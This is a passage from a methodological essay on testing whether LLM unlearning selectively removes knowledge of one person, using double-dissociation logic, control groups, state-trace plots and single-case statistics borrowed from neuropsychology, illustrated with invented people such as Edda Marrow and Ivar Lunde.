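Testers should ask the same questions about the controls as about the target. Chang et al. (2025), in *Which Retain Set Matters for LLM Unlearning?*, found that similar sentence structure may matter more in unlearning a person than a shared subject area or a relationship between the people. Training a model to fail at "Where was Edda Marrow born?" may damage its answers to "Where was X born?" for everyone. A tester who asks where Marrow was born but asks only about the controls' careers will miss that damage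 and report a selective loss.

The answer format can mislead, as faces and names did in the clinic. In the biography experiment, Krishnan and colleagues also tested the model on people who had no part in the unlearning. Its performance on these people fell by 25% when it answered questions, but by only 10% when it completed biographies. If a tester questioned the model about the target but had it complete biographies of the controls, the model would seem to have lost more knowledge of the target even if the damage was the same for everyone.

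The wrong options in a multiple-choice test need to be chosen as carefully as the questions. Rouse and colleagues made their naming task demanding by using the names of other famous people of the same gender with similar occupations as the wrong options. Of the patients who had lost part of the left temporal lobe, 70% had a deficit on this task, but only 30% had one on the task with professions, although both tasks used famous faces. Names may be harder to retrieve than professions, or the wrong professions may have been easier to rule out. In both cases, a target tested on names would not be comparable to a control tested on professions.

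### Near neighbors, strangers and other uses of the name

A control person who matches Marrow on all these points may still have no connection to her, and damage from unlearning tends to be worst close to the target. *What Should LLMs Forget* (2026) found that the model's answers deteriorated more on retained examples that were nearer to the forget set in its internal representations. Controls made up entirely of people unconnected to Marrow would miss much of this damage.

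People and facts can be near the target in several ways. *Standard vs. Modular Sampling* (Bushipaka et al., 2025) uses the example of Benedetto Varchi, a Florentine humanist. Facts about Florence are direct neighbors of the fact that he was born there. Leonardo Bruni and Petrarch are indirect neighbors, because they resemble Varchi without being part of the fact. A tester could also use the rule in *Opt-Out* unchanged. It selects the ten people with the most page views over the past three years from those who have mutual Wikipedia links with the target. Because this rule favors famous people, the neighbors of a little-known target may be far better known than the target, so their starting scores need checking.

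For Marrow, the near neighbors include her husband, her mother and her brother, and the strangers are scientists and company founders of similar obscurity with no connection to her. It's best to report the results for the two groups separately. If the model's knowledge of the strangers is intact but its knowledge of the family is not, the method's effect has spread from Marrow to the people around her. If both have declined equally, the damage is probably general.

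General-knowledge questions are an even more distant comparison. *Unveiling Entity-Level Unlearning for Large Language Models* draws its retain set from TriviaQA, a collection of trivia questions, though it also tests the altered model on real authors. Trivia questions can show that a model still works, but they aren't matched to the target person in any way.

SUITE, a test set that Peleg, Singh and colleagues (2026) built in *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly*, shows most clearly how much the choice matters. It has controls at many distances from the target. In one test, they removed facts about the 1986 Challenger space shuttle disaster from a Llama model with 3 billion weights, using a simple training set modeled on an earlier benchmark. They then asked four kinds of question that the removal should not have affected. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for three of the methods.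 Two of these, gradient difference and NPO, appeared earlier. The third, RMU, pushes the model's internal representation of the forget set in a random direction.

| Questions that should be unaffected | Original model | Gradient difference | NPO | RMU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 86 | 64 | 85 | 84 |
| Same form, unrelated subject | 36 | 6 | 26 | 34 |
| "Challenger" in another sense | 70 | 42 | 58 | 56 |
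| Other facts about the shuttle | 44 | 0 | 16 | 0 |

After RMU, the model could not answer any questions about the rest of the shuttle's history, such as the year of its first flight. Someone who had tested NPO or RMU only on general knowledge would have concluded that it did almost no harm.

The questions about "Challenger" in another sense were about things like the Dodge Challenger, a car, and Challenger Deep, the deepest part of the ocean. All five existing methods that Peleg and colleagues tried in this comparison lowered the model's score on these questions, to between 42% and 64%. They looked at ten of the questions in detail, and the model altered by RMU answered every one with gibberish. When "challenger" was written with a small "c", it gave plausible answers to the same questions, though many were wrong. The model seems to have been reacting to the capitalized word rather than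 to the disaster. The researchers' own method, JensUn++, kept the score at 70%, but it also lost all the other facts about the shuttle.

Training on a wider range of retained questions helped some methods. After gradient difference, average accuracy on everything the model should have kept was 45% with the full SUITE training set and 24% with the simple one, compared with 51% in the original model. NPO did not improve by this measure.

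Peleg and colleagues also show why control questions must not come from the retain set. After NPO, the model's accuracy rose from 28% to 77% on reworded versions of the retain questions it had trained on, but fell from 36% to 21% on new questions about equally close topics. If a tester chose control people from the retain set, the altered model might answer questions about them more accurately than the original did, and the removal would look more selective than it was.

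The Challenger disaster is an event and the model is small, so these percentages may not hold for a person's name in a larger model. Still, names have the same weakness. A method that reacts to the word "Marrow" could damage what the model knows about bone marrow, the vegetable, and everyone else with that surname. "Edda" is also the title of two medieval Icelandic works. A few questions about each of these would show whether the model has lost its knowledge of the person or has started making mistakes when the name appears. I would also add a few named things that aren't people, such as small companies and local landmarks, rather than more trivia, for the reason KS's case suggests.

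### How a bad control group misleads

Suppose a developer reports removing knowledge of Marrow from a model. The original model answered 20 questions about her correctly, and the altered one answers 8 of them correctly. The tester has two possible control groups, five heads of government and five little-known scientists. There are 20 questions about each person, and the original model answered them all correctly. The invented numbers below show two possible outcomes.

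| | Correct before | Correct after, case 1 | Correct after, case 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edda Marrow | 20 | 8 (40%) | 8 (40%) |
| Five heads of government | 100 | 95 (95%) | 45 (45%) |
| Five little-known scientists | 100 | 42 (42%) | 90 (90%) |

In case 1, a tester who uses the heads of government as controls finds a gap of 55 points and reports a selective removal. With the scientists as controls, the gap is 2 points. The method has damaged the model's knowledge of obscure people in general, including Marrow.

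A similar pattern can appear without any unlearning. *Perplexity Ranks Activation Quantisers but Understates What They Remove* (2026) studied quantization, which rounds the numbers inside a model to make it cheaper to run. Each model answered the same 2,000 factual questions before and after. Under the best of the most aggressive settings, each model lost 139 to 164 correct answers and gained 44 to 58. Facts that fewer models knew were lost first. Random noise of the same strength removed even more knowledge, so an untargeted disturbance can look like deliberate removal of the least-known facts.

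Case 2 shows the opposite mistake. The method has removed much of what the model knew about Marrow and done little harm to its knowledge of people like her, but it has also damaged facts about the most famous people. Marrow has lost only 5 points more than the heads of government, so a tester who compares her with them would wrongly dismiss the removal as general damage. She has lost 50 points more than the scientists.

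*The Asymmetric Harms of LLM Compression* (2026) found that after compression, models were usually still more accurate on well-known facts than on obscure ones, but had often lost a larger share of their original accuracy on the well-known facts. This tendency was strong on one dataset and much less consistent on another. A tester therefore can't assume that obscure facts are more fragile and correct for that. It is safer to include controls at several levels of fame and measure how the damage varies with fame in the model being tested.

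Many real results will fall between these extremes. If the model in case 1 had kept 2 of the 20 facts about Marrow, it would have lost 90% of them, compared with 58% for the matched scientists. The best estimate would then be that 32 percentage points of the loss were specific to Marrow and the other 58 were general damage. But there are only five matched scientists, and the loss will vary among them, so the tester still has to work out whether 32 points is more than the ordinary variation between obscure people.

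## Running and scoring a double dissociation between two people

The tester can use statistics to determine whether those 32 points exceed the ordinary variation, but not to rule out Teuber's objection that the facts about Marrow may have been more fragile. To test that objection, the tester needs a second copy of the model, from which the developer has tried to remove the facts about someone else instead.

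### Two removals and two people

The developer starts with two copies of the same trained model. Using the same method on both, the developer tries to remove knowledge of Edda Marrow from copy M and of Ivar Lunde from copy L. Lunde is an invented glaciologist whom the tester has matched to Marrow. The tester then asks both copies the same questions about both people. If both removals are selective, copy M fails only the questions about Marrow, and copy L fails only those about Lunde. This is Teuber's arrangement, with the two copies in place of his two patients and the two people in place of his two tasks.

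*Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) reports crossed tests of this kind on broad abilities, covering 46 tasks and six models. The researchers identified the neurons that mattered most for one task, switched them off and tested the model on other tasks. Switching off language neurons lowered performance on other language tasks by 20.4%, but on tasks in other domains by less than 0.5%. The models made grammatical errors but still reasoned well. Without their neurons for physical reasoning, they drew wrong conclusions in well-formed sentences. Two people may be far harder to separate, because two Norwegian scientists have much more in common than grammar and physical reasoning do.

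The design also works with more than two targets. *PreUnlearn* (2026) crossed 100 forget sets with 100 evaluation sets, for 10,000 results. Any two of those forget sets and their matching evaluation sets form a crossed design like the one for Marrow and Lunde.

### How one shared system can look like two

Davies, following the psychologist Tim Shallice, shows that a single damaged system can produce a pattern that resembles a double dissociation. In this pattern, each copy does worst on the person the developer tried to remove from it.

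Shallice's simplest example is a patient who can read common words but not rare ones. Rare words are harder to read, so this pattern doesn't show that the brain has a separate system for them. He describes such cases in terms of a resource, which is whatever a system needs to work. Damage reduces the resource, and performance never improves as the resource shrinks. A performance/resource curve plots the score on a task against the resource left. Two tasks that draw on the same system can have very different curves.

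Bates and colleagues describe three tasks on which scores fall differently as capacity is lost. On the first, the score falls in a straight line. On the second, which is well practiced, it stays near the maximum until much of the capacity is gone, then drops sharply. On the third, it follows an S-shaped curve, and losing up to 30% of capacity has almost no effect. They then imagine two patients who have lost 25% and 70% of the capacity. The first patient does better on the S-shaped task than on the straight-line task, and the second does the reverse. A clinician could easily conclude that each task depends on its own system, although the patients differ only in how much capacity they have lost.

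Facts in a language model can have different curves too, as Krishnan and colleagues found when OLMo-7B lost rare facts faster than frequent ones.

The invented scores below show how this could mislead someone testing the removal of Marrow and Lunde. The untouched model answers every question about both people correctly.

| | Correct on Marrow | Correct on Lunde |
|---|---|---|
| Case 1: copy L, light removal of Lunde | 95% | 70% |
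| Case 1: copy M, heavy removal of Marrow | 5% | 20% |
| Case 2: copy L, removal of Lunde | 95% | 10% |
| Case 2: copy M, removal of Marrow | 8% | 93% |

In case 1, each removal harmed its target most, but this could happen even if the facts about both people depend on the same weights and both removals simply damage those weights. Suppose the facts about Marrow survive light damage but are mostly lost under heavy damage, while the facts about Lunde are lost more steadily. A light dose could then leave scores of 95% for Marrow and 70% for Lunde, and a heavy dose 5% and 20%. These scores depend only on the dose, so they would be the same if the developer had swapped the targets and kept the doses unchanged.

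Davies sets out two patterns that tell these cases apart. Applied to the two copies, they are:

- **DD1:** Copy L does significantly better on Marrow than on Lunde, and copy M does significantly better on Lunde than on Marrow.
- **DD2:** On Marrow, copy L does significantly better than copy M. On Lunde, copy M does significantly better than copy L.

Case 1 meets DD1 but not DD2, because copy L scores higher than copy M on both people. Case 2 meets both, and one shared resource can't explain it. Copy L's higher score on Marrow (95% against 8%) would require it to have more of the resource left than copy M, but copy M's higher score on Lunde (93% against 10%) would require the opposite. DD2 therefore rules out a single resource that both removals reduce by different amounts, but it doesn't rule out every explanation that doesn't involve separate storage.

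DD2 compares two copies on the same questions, so it doesn't matter whether one person's facts are easier than the other's. It can hold when DD1 doesn't. If copy L scored 95% on Marrow and 60% on Lunde, and copy M scored 80% and 75%, both copies would do better on Marrow, but L would still score higher than M on Marrow and lower than M on Lunde.

Labels such as "impaired" and "normal" can't replace this comparison. Suppose the tester counts any score of at least 80% as normal, and the two copies score 79% and 81% on Lunde. One copy counts as impaired and the other as normal, but the difference could easily be chance. Davies points out that results can satisfy DD1, with each copy's better score in the normal range, without satisfying DD2.

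A summary index can lead to the same mistake. *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest* (2026) ran a crossed test on small networks that judged either motion or color, and computed a double dissociation index from the drops in accuracy on and off target. Anyone who builds an index for two people has to decide which drops to compare. In case 1, the heavy removal targeted Marrow and lowered her score by 95 points and Lunde's by 80. The light removal targeted Lunde and lowered his score by 30 points and Marrow's by 5. Comparing within each copy gives a positive result both times, because the target's score fell more than the other person's. Comparing within each person gives a positive result only for Marrow, because Lunde's score fell more when he wasn't the target than when he was.

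### Reversed association

The argument against a single resource assumes that both scores fall as the resource shrinks. Henson (2011), in *How to discover modules in mind and brain*, points out that one variable can still produce a crossover if one score rises and the other falls as the variable increases.

This could happen in a model if the two people were Edda Marrow and her mother Ruth, and the questions used only their surname. A single internal tendency might determine which woman the model associates with "Marrow." One removal could push that tendency toward Ruth and the other toward Edda. The scores would cross even though the model still had all the facts about both women. Using full names would remove this ambiguity, but a tester may not think of every such tendency.

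Dunn and Kirsner (1988), in *Discovering Functionally Independent Mental Processes*, proposed a test that doesn't depend on the direction in which each score moves. They called the pattern a reversed association. Kadlec and van Rooij, in *Beyond Existence*, define it as a combination of two findings:

1. Between one pair of conditions, both scores change in the same direction.
2. Between another pair, which may share a condition with the first, one score rises and the other falls.

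If both scores depend on a single variable, and each score either always rises or always falls as that variable increases, then the two scores must always move in the same direction or always move in opposite directions. In a reversed association, they sometimes move in the same direction and sometimes in opposite directions, so no single variable of this kind can explain both scores.

In case 2, the untouched model can serve as the extra condition, so no further copy is needed. It scores 100% on both people, while copy L scores lower on both, with 95% on Marrow and 10% on Lunde. From copy L to copy M, one score rises and the other falls. If the five-point drop for Marrow isn't due to chance, this is a reversed association. A perfectly clean removal wouldn't produce one, because if copy L still scored 100% on Marrow and copy M still scored 100% on Lunde, a single dial could explain all the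 scores. Turning it one way from its original position would lower only Lunde's score, and turning it the other way would lower only Marrow's.

Dunn and Kirsner also thought that a reversed association required processes that vary independently. Kadlec and van Rooij disproved this with a counterexample. Suppose one process has strength p and a second has strength −p². If one score is the sum of the two, it rises from 0.16 at p = 0.2 to 0.25 at p = 0.5, then falls to 0 at p = 1. If the other score simply rises with p, the two scores rise together at first and then move in opposite directions, although neither process can change without the other. Kadlec and van Rooij also showed that a crossover is enough to rule out a single process if every relationship in the system runs in the same direction. DD2 is therefore usually sufficient for a removal test if the tester has good reason to think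 that damage can only lower scores.

With more than a few conditions, the pattern is easier to spot on a state-trace plot, which shows the score on one task against the score on the other. Here, each altered copy is one point, with its score on Marrow on one axis and its score on Lunde on the other. If a single resource explains the results, all the points should lie close to one rising curve.

*Disappearing dissociations in experimental psychology* (Stephens, Matzke and Hayes, 2019) applied this method to influential evidence for separate mental processes from nine papers on reasoning and 28 on category learning. Many of the dissociations disappeared. In one experiment, time pressure had seemed to weaken logical reasoning and strengthen the influence of prior beliefs, which suggested two kinds of thinking. On a state-trace plot, the results lay very close to a single rising curve. The original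 analyses had assumed that a given change in the underlying process always changes a score by the same amount, which is rarely true of scores with a maximum and a minimum.

However, a state-trace plot can't show how many systems a model has. Ashby and Bamber (2022) prove in *State trace analysis* that the plot shows how many quantities vary across the conditions, and a single system may have several. If the points fall on one rising curve, there is no double dissociation, but there may still be a single dissociation.

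### Varying the strength of removal

Case 1 misleads because one removal was light and the other heavy. The remedy is to run both at several strengths. Here is what the tester might have found in case 1 by doing so:

| Strength | Copy M: Marrow | Copy M: Lunde | Copy L: Marrow | Copy L: Lunde |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94% | 71% | 95% | 70% |
| 2 | 78% | 50% | 80% | 51% |
| 3 | 31% | 34% | 29% | 33% |
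| 4 | 5% | 20% | 6% | 21% |

The original comparison set copy L at strength 1 against copy M at strength 4. At equal strength, the two removals have almost the same effect, and all eight points lie along one curve on a state-trace plot. If the removals had been selective, the points for copy M would have moved away from the untouched model mainly along Marrow's axis, and those for copy L mainly along Lunde's.

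The same settings can cause different amounts of damage. *PreUnlearn* measured how much worse the altered models predicted text close to the forget set. Gradient ascent multiplied perplexity, a measure of prediction error, by up to 12.85, while NPO multiplied it by at most 1.65. *Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?* compared two other methods under identical settings and found that the same protocol could support opposite conclusions about which was better. Without tuning, many runs removed as much of what the model should have kept as of what it should have lost. Even one method with one setting may damage the two people's facts unequally, because the model may have learned Marrow's more deeply than Lunde's. The tester therefore has to match the amount of damage rather than the settings.

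One way to control for severity is to measure it on something that favors neither person, such as the average loss on unconnected control people. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) took a similar approach when it disabled parts of language models one at a time to see whether reading and writing suffered differently. It controlled for severity with the average change in the model's next-token probabilities, which favors neither ability. The study also withdrew two of its own summary statistics, one because it had no fixed scale and the other because a term common to both scores explained the result.

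Once there is a neutral measure, the tester can adjust the copies until they agree on it. *GRU* (2025) used a method that blends the weights from before and after unlearning:

blended weights = (1 − a) × original weights + a × unlearned weights

The blend is the original model when a is 0 and the fully unlearned model when a is 1. The study used blends that retained 85%, 90% or 95% of performance on material the model should keep. A tester could blend copies M and L until both retained 95% and then compare them on Marrow and Lunde. The comparison would apply only to the blended copies, so a developer who plans to release the full-strength version would have to test that version too.

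The alternative is to fix the amount of forgetting and compare how much other knowledge is lost. Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt (2026), in *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning*, did this with six small models that differed in how separately they represented biology and other knowledge. For the same loss of biology knowledge, the most separated models lost about a quarter as much other knowledge under two unlearning methods, and somewhat less under a third method.

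Matching at a single point is risky if the curves cross, because the result then depends on the point chosen. *Learning-Time Encoding Shapes Unlearning in LLMs* (2025) instead varied the setting that balances forgetting against retention and plotted the whole curve. It notes that curves from differently trained models may start at different points, and so may curves for different people. If the untouched model scored 100% on Marrow and 85% on Lunde, the tester should plot both the raw scores and the share of the starting score that remains. The study also summarized each curve by the area under it, but two curves that cross can have the same area, so the plot is worth keeping.

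The tester learns most from removal strengths that leave scores well away from both ends of the scale. If both removals are so strong that both copies fail on both people, the tester can't see that they were selective at half the strength. With four answer options, guessing gives about 25%, so a model that knows nothing and one that knows very little will score about the same. At the other end, a perfect score on easy questions may hide considerable damage, as in the S-shaped curve of Bates and colleagues. In some of the tests by Krishnan and colleagues, OLMo-7B had stopped giving many frequent facts in its answers, but on true-or-false questions a score based on its probabilities never fell below 99%, so a tester using only that score would have missed the loss.

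### Comparing one person with a group

DD2 requires a significant difference between the copies on each person. Since both copies answer the same questions, the tester needs only the questions that exactly one copy answers correctly. Suppose that of 40 questions about Marrow, copy L alone answers 25 correctly and copy M alone answers 3. If the copies knew equally much about her, each of these 28 questions would be like a coin toss, and a split at least this uneven would happen about three times in 100,000. This is McNemar's test, which *Graph-Guided Selective Unlearning for Language Models* (2026) used to compare two versions of a model on the same questions. The tester then repeats the test for Lunde, where copy M has to do better.

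Even a clear difference between the copies may be no larger for Marrow than for other people. Comparing her with the controls raises a problem familiar from neuropsychology, where there is one patient and a small control group. Rittmo and McIntosh, in *The R package singcar*, describe the standard test, which the psychologists Crawford and Howell brought into the field:

t = (x − m) / (s√((n + 1)/n))

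Here x is the loss for the target person, m is the average loss for the control people, s is the standard deviation of their losses, and n is the number of control people. The result has n − 1 degrees of freedom, which determine how large t must be to count as unusual.

Suppose copy M has lost 22 percentage points on Marrow. On 20 control people it has lost an average of 4 points, with a standard deviation of 6. Then

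t = (22 − 4) / (6 × √(21/20)) = 18 / 6.15 = 2.93

on 19 degrees of freedom. The one-sided p-value is about 0.004. In this test it is also an estimate of how many people like the controls would lose more than Marrow did, about one in 230. Simply dividing 18 by 6 and reading the result as a z-score would give about one in 740. Rittmo and McIntosh explain that this shortcut treats the standard deviation of a small sample as if it were exact, when small samples more often underestimate it.

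The test also settles the case left open earlier, in which the model lost 90% of its facts about Marrow and an average of 58% for five matched scientists. With five controls, this 32-point gap is significant at the 5% level if the standard deviation of the controls' losses is below about 14 points. With 20 controls, the standard deviation could be as high as 18. Part of that variation comes from which questions are chosen. If the model can still answer 42% of all possible questions about each scientist, scores on 20 randomly chosen questions will vary by chance with a standard deviation of 11 points. With 100 questions, this falls to 5. Asking more questions about each person may therefore help as much as adding more controls.

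The formula assumes that the controls' losses follow a bell curve. Losses after unlearning may well not, because the model may lose nothing about most people and a great deal about a few. *Testing for a deficit in single-case studies* (2006) simulated lopsided distributions with heavy tails and found that a false alarm rate that should have been 5% rose to as much as 9.96% with the t formula and 14.31% with z-scores. Comparing ranks is a simple check that doesn't assume a bell curve. If Marrow were no different from 20 well-matched controls, she would have the largest loss of the 21 only about 4.8% of the time.

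### Testing the difference between two scores

An unusual loss in copy M does not by itself establish a dissociation. By the conventional criteria, a patient shows a classical dissociation if one score is impaired and the other is within normal limits. But the two scores can be almost equal, like the 79% and 81% above. Crawford and colleagues therefore also required the difference between the scores to be unusual compared with the differences found in controls. In simulations reported in *Evaluation of criteria for classical dissociations in single case*, healthy controls often met the conventional criteria but rarely met the stricter ones. *Simple dissociations for a higher-powered neuropsychology* argues that only the unusual difference is logically necessary, and that requiring it alone makes real dissociations easier to detect.

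For a removal test, the two scores can be the losses for Marrow in copy M and copy L. Each control person also has a loss in each copy. Since all of these are in percentage points, the tester can use the simpler version of the difference test that Rittmo and McIntosh give:

t = ((x₁ − m₁) − (x₂ − m₂)) / √((s₁² + s₂² − 2rs₁s₂) × (n + 1)/n)

The subscript 1 refers to copy M and 2 to copy L, and r is the correlation between the controls' losses in the two copies. Suppose Marrow's score falls by 22 points in copy M and 5 in copy L, while the 20 controls lose an average of 4 points in copy M and 5 in copy L, with a standard deviation of 6 in both copies and a correlation of 0.7. The numerator is again 18, but the denominator is now 4.76, so t is 3.78.

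If the losses were uncorrelated, t would be only 2.07. People whose facts are fragile in one copy will tend to have fragile facts in the other, so a large difference between the copies is more surprising. Bates and colleagues found that correlation also mattered in two groups of patients, drawn from 204 people tested for language problems and 146 tested for neglect (a failure to attend to one side of space). When they ignored the correlation between tests, they missed many dissociations, especially if the tests were highly correlated. A patient with two moderate scores may be unusual if those scores rarely occur together, even though a patient with two very low scores may be typical.

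To complete the double dissociation, the tester repeats the calculation for Lunde with the copies reversed. The direct comparison in DD2 is still needed, because the t-test checks only whether the difference for Marrow is larger than the difference for other people. DD2 requires each copy to outscore the other on one of the two people.

When the scores are on different scales, such as accuracy and probability, the tester has to standardize them first, which requires a more complicated formula. Rittmo and McIntosh warn that this version of the test becomes unreliable when both scores are extreme. If both were eight standard deviations from the controls' average, with no real difference between them, the test would give a false positive nearly 35% of the time instead of 5%. Heavy removals can easily produce extreme losses, which is another reason to include lighter removals. The same software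 can also adjust for a third variable, so a tester who can't find enough controls as well known as Marrow could adjust for differences in fame.

### Repeating the removal

All of these tests take the two copies as given. A developer who ran the same removals again might get different results, because training involves random choices, such as the order of the examples. A number called a seed determines those choices. *On the importance of multiple training seeds for evaluating machine unlearning* (Lanyon, Finke and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes the training seed, used to train the original model, from the unlearning seed, used for the removal. Many studies run the removal several times on a single trained model. These repeats don't show how the result would vary if the original model had been trained with a different seed, and some removal methods give exactly the same result every time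 they are run on the same model.

For an average over I trained models with J removals from each, Lanyon and colleagues give

variance of the average = (training variance + unlearning variance / J) / I

Suppose the training variance is 36 and the unlearning variance is 9, in squared percentage points. Ten removals from one trained model give an average with a standard deviation of 6.1 points, and more removals from that model could not bring it below 6. Ten removals spread evenly over five trained models reduce it to 2.8.

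Lanyon and colleagues trained image classifiers with 75 seeds and ran ten removals for each. When they removed a whole class of images, the results of most methods varied more with the training seed than with the unlearning seed. They also unlearned TOFU authors from five versions of a Llama model with a billion weights. With gradient ascent, the results covered nearly the full range of possible outcomes. Teaching the model the TOFU authors took only about ten minutes per version, so it was practical to repeat that step.

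The amount of repetition a claim needs depends on its scope. A claim that a particular released model has forgotten Marrow requires testing that model, but not models trained from other seeds. A claim that this model stores Marrow's and Lunde's facts separately enough to remove either person's requires removing each person's facts several times, starting from the same weights each time. A claim that a method can selectively remove knowledge of people requires several trained models. *Graph-Guided Selective Unlearning* reports that it used one training seed, and it does not present variation between test questions as variation between runs.

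A heavy removal may need more repetitions than a light one. When Yu and colleagues repeated their unlearning experiments on a small Qwen model with four seeds, the results were close together for the first few steps and then spread steadily apart.

### Many targets and selected cases

A developer who receives one removal request will probably receive more. If a tester checks 20 people at the 5% level and none of the removals was selective, there is a 64% chance that at least one will appear to be, assuming the tests are independent. The simplest correction divides the threshold by the number of people, which gives 0.25% for 20. Marrow's p-value of about 0.4% would pass on its own but fail as one of 20. Her loss would have to be nearly 24 points, instead of 22, to pass.

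This correction is stricter than necessary when the results are correlated, as they will be if all the people are similar. *Reading Without a Reader* tested many parts of a model and used a permutation test, which accounts for this correlation. In such a test, the researcher repeatedly shuffles the labels that should make a difference and records the largest effect in each shuffle. An observed effect counts as real only if it exceeds nearly all of those maximums.

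Testing many people or many parts of a model and reporting only the most striking case can also mislead. Suppose a removal targets no one in particular and makes the model lose 10% of its facts about everyone. If the tester asks 20 questions about each of 100 people, there is about a two-in-three chance that the model will appear to have lost 30% or more of its facts about at least one of them. The removal did no more damage to that person's facts than to anyone else's, so the expected loss on 20 new questions about them is still 10%. Asking the original questions again wouldn't reveal this, because the model would probably make the same mistakes.

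*Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026) looked for sets of attention heads, the parallel units within an attention layer, that, when disabled, make a model write like a patient with a particular language disorder. It searched separately on two writing tasks, the Cinderella task and the sandwich task, and used an automatic classifier to judge the results. In a comparison of 18 sets that had worked on the task used to find them, only one also worked on the other task. Some pairs of sets shared heads, but disabling only the shared heads didn't produce the disorder on either task. Anyone who saw only each set's results on the task used to find it might have concluded that the study had located 18 disorders.

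Choosing the strength of a removal is also a form of selection. A tester who tries ten strengths and reports the one with the largest gap between Marrow and Lunde has had ten chances to get a large gap by luck. It is best to divide the questions into two sets before testing. The tester can use one set to choose the pair of people and the strengths, and should calculate the reported scores and p-values only from the other.

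## Why a double dissociation does not prove separate storage

Suppose the tester finds that, on fresh questions and in repeated removals, copy M still fails on Edda Marrow and answers correctly on Ivar Lunde, while copy L does the reverse. A single system can produce this pattern in several ways, and in some of them the model still has every fact about both people. The pattern therefore doesn't prove that the model keeps Marrow's facts in one set of weights and Lunde's in another, or that each removal deleted one set.

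### How one system can fail in two ways

Chater (2003), in *How Much Can We Learn from Double Dissociations?*, compares patients to people with food allergies. One person can eat peanuts but not prawns, and another has the reverse pattern. Both foods pass through the same digestive system, and the allergies reflect small chemical differences in how it handles them, but someone who knew nothing about anatomy might infer that people have two digestive systems. Similarly, two tasks can share almost everything, and damage to the tiny part specific to each can still produce an arbitrarily extreme double dissociation.

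In a language model, the tiny part could be whatever recognizes a name. Suppose one neuron responds to "Edda Marrow" and another to "Ivar Lunde", and both feed into the same large set of weights, which stores the facts about both people. Disabling the first neuron in one copy of the model and the second in another would produce a perfect double dissociation without removing any facts. Peleg and colleagues may have seen something similar in the Challenger test, where one altered model seemed to react to the capitalized word rather than to the disaster.

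Two tasks can show a double dissociation even if neither has a part of its own. Chater describes two athletes with blisters on their throwing hands, one from practicing the javelin and the other from putting the shot. The blisters ruin each athlete's performance in the event that caused them but have little effect on the other event. Both events use the same hand and nearly all the rest of the body, but they press on different areas of the hand.

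A toy model with two weights, a and b, shows how this works for facts:

score on Marrow = 2a + b

score on Lunde = a + 2b

| Change to the model | a | b | Score on Marrow | Score on Lunde |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Set a to zero | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Set b to zero | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Edit aimed at Marrow | −1 | 2 | 0 | 3 |
| Edit aimed at Lunde | 2 | −1 | 3 | 0 |

Both scores depend on both weights, so neither weight is specific to either person. But setting one weight to zero in each copy produces a modest crossover that meets DD2, the comparison between copies that rules out a single resource. Adjusting both weights together produces a perfect crossover. An unlearning method that can adjust billions of weights together has far more ways to produce a crossover.

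Chater's last example concerns back-up strategies. People normally stand up and use their right hand both to write on a blackboard and to pick fruit. Someone who injures that hand can no longer write but can pick fruit with the left. Someone who injures their legs can write sitting down but can't pick fruit. Both tasks may normally rely on the hand and the legs to the same extent, and the double dissociation comes entirely from which back-up strategies work for each task after an injury.

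A model may also have back-ups. Geva and colleagues found that attention layers often hold links between subjects and attributes, in addition to what the early MLPs supply. Suppose that recalling facts about either Marrow or Lunde normally requires both the early MLPs and the attention layers. If the attention layers hold a second copy of Marrow's facts but not of Lunde's, damage to the early MLPs could remove Lunde's facts and spare Marrow's. Damage elsewhere could remove Marrow's facts and spare Lunde's if only Lunde's could be recalled without the damaged part.

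### A blind spot and a circuit

A double dissociation can appear even when there are no separate parts. Davies quotes an example from Shallice about two patients with scotomas, or blind spots. One sees perfectly at 9 degrees from the center of vision but not at 15, and the other shows the reverse. This is a double dissociation, but it makes little sense to assign the two positions to different systems, because the cells that respond to them belong to one continuous map.

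A model might represent people as points in a shared space, with Marrow and Lunde at different points among many scientists. Each removal could then damage the region around its target. A tester could check for this by also testing the model on people who resemble Marrow to varying degrees. If the losses shrink gradually as the resemblance weakens, the removal probably affected a region of a shared space rather than a store with a boundary.

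Chater and Ganis (1991), in *Double Dissociation and Isolable Cognitive Processes*, tested the inference on a mechanism they understood completely, a small electrical circuit of the kind that stores one bit in a computer. The circuit has seven logic gates and two modes. In repetition mode, it passes on a stream of a's and b's as they arrive. In rehearsal mode, it holds one letter and ignores later input. They worked out what cutting each wire or damaging each gate would do. Five of these lesions abolished only repetition, nine abolished only rehearsal, and 16 abolished both.

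The circuit has no repetition module or rehearsal module, although anyone who saw only those counts might draw a diagram with both and a switch to choose between them. One pair of gates lets input in or shuts it out, another pair forms a loop that holds the current letter, and both tasks need both pairs. All five lesions that abolished only repetition left the output stuck on b once the first b had arrived.

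DD2 can't detect this mistake, because a logic gate can fail in more than one way. Its output may stick at 0 or 1, or the gate may pass on one of its inputs. Chater and Ganis found that equally severe faults in a gate could affect the two tasks very differently.

### Lesions in artificial networks

Artificial neural networks are a closer comparison, because they learn their tasks without anyone having to build in a separate store for each. Bullinaria and Chater (1993), in *Double Dissociation in Artificial Neural Networks*, trained small networks with 8 inputs, 16 hidden units (the units between input and output) and 8 outputs. The networks had to copy a string of eight bits, except that they had to flip the last three bits if the first four were all the same. Of the 256 possible strings, 224 followed the main rule and 32 the exception. The table shows some of the strongest effects of damage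 in a typical network.

| Damage | Errors on the main rule | Errors on the exception |
|---|---|---|
| Remove one hidden unit | 0.9% | 50.0% |
| Remove a different hidden unit | 50.0% | 25.0% |
| Cut one connection | 0.4% | 50.0% |
| Cut a different connection | 41.5% | 0.0% |
| Scale all weights by the same factor | 0.0% | 96.9% |

Cutting a single connection in each of two copies of the network was enough to produce a clear crossover. A few units and connections had so much influence that the network failed without them, although none of them performed an identifiable function on its own. Bullinaria and Chater therefore did not conclude that the network had one module for the rule and another for the exception.

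In larger networks the double dissociations disappeared. Bullinaria, in *Connectionist Neuropsychology* (2005), explains this with a ratio. Each output unit adds up contributions from the hidden units, so for any one hidden unit

C = its contribution / the sum of all contributions

If C is much less than 1, removing the unit hardly changes the output. If C is greater than 1, removing the unit reverses the sign of the sum. Many contributions were larger than the total in a network with 30 hidden units, but very few were in a network with 100.

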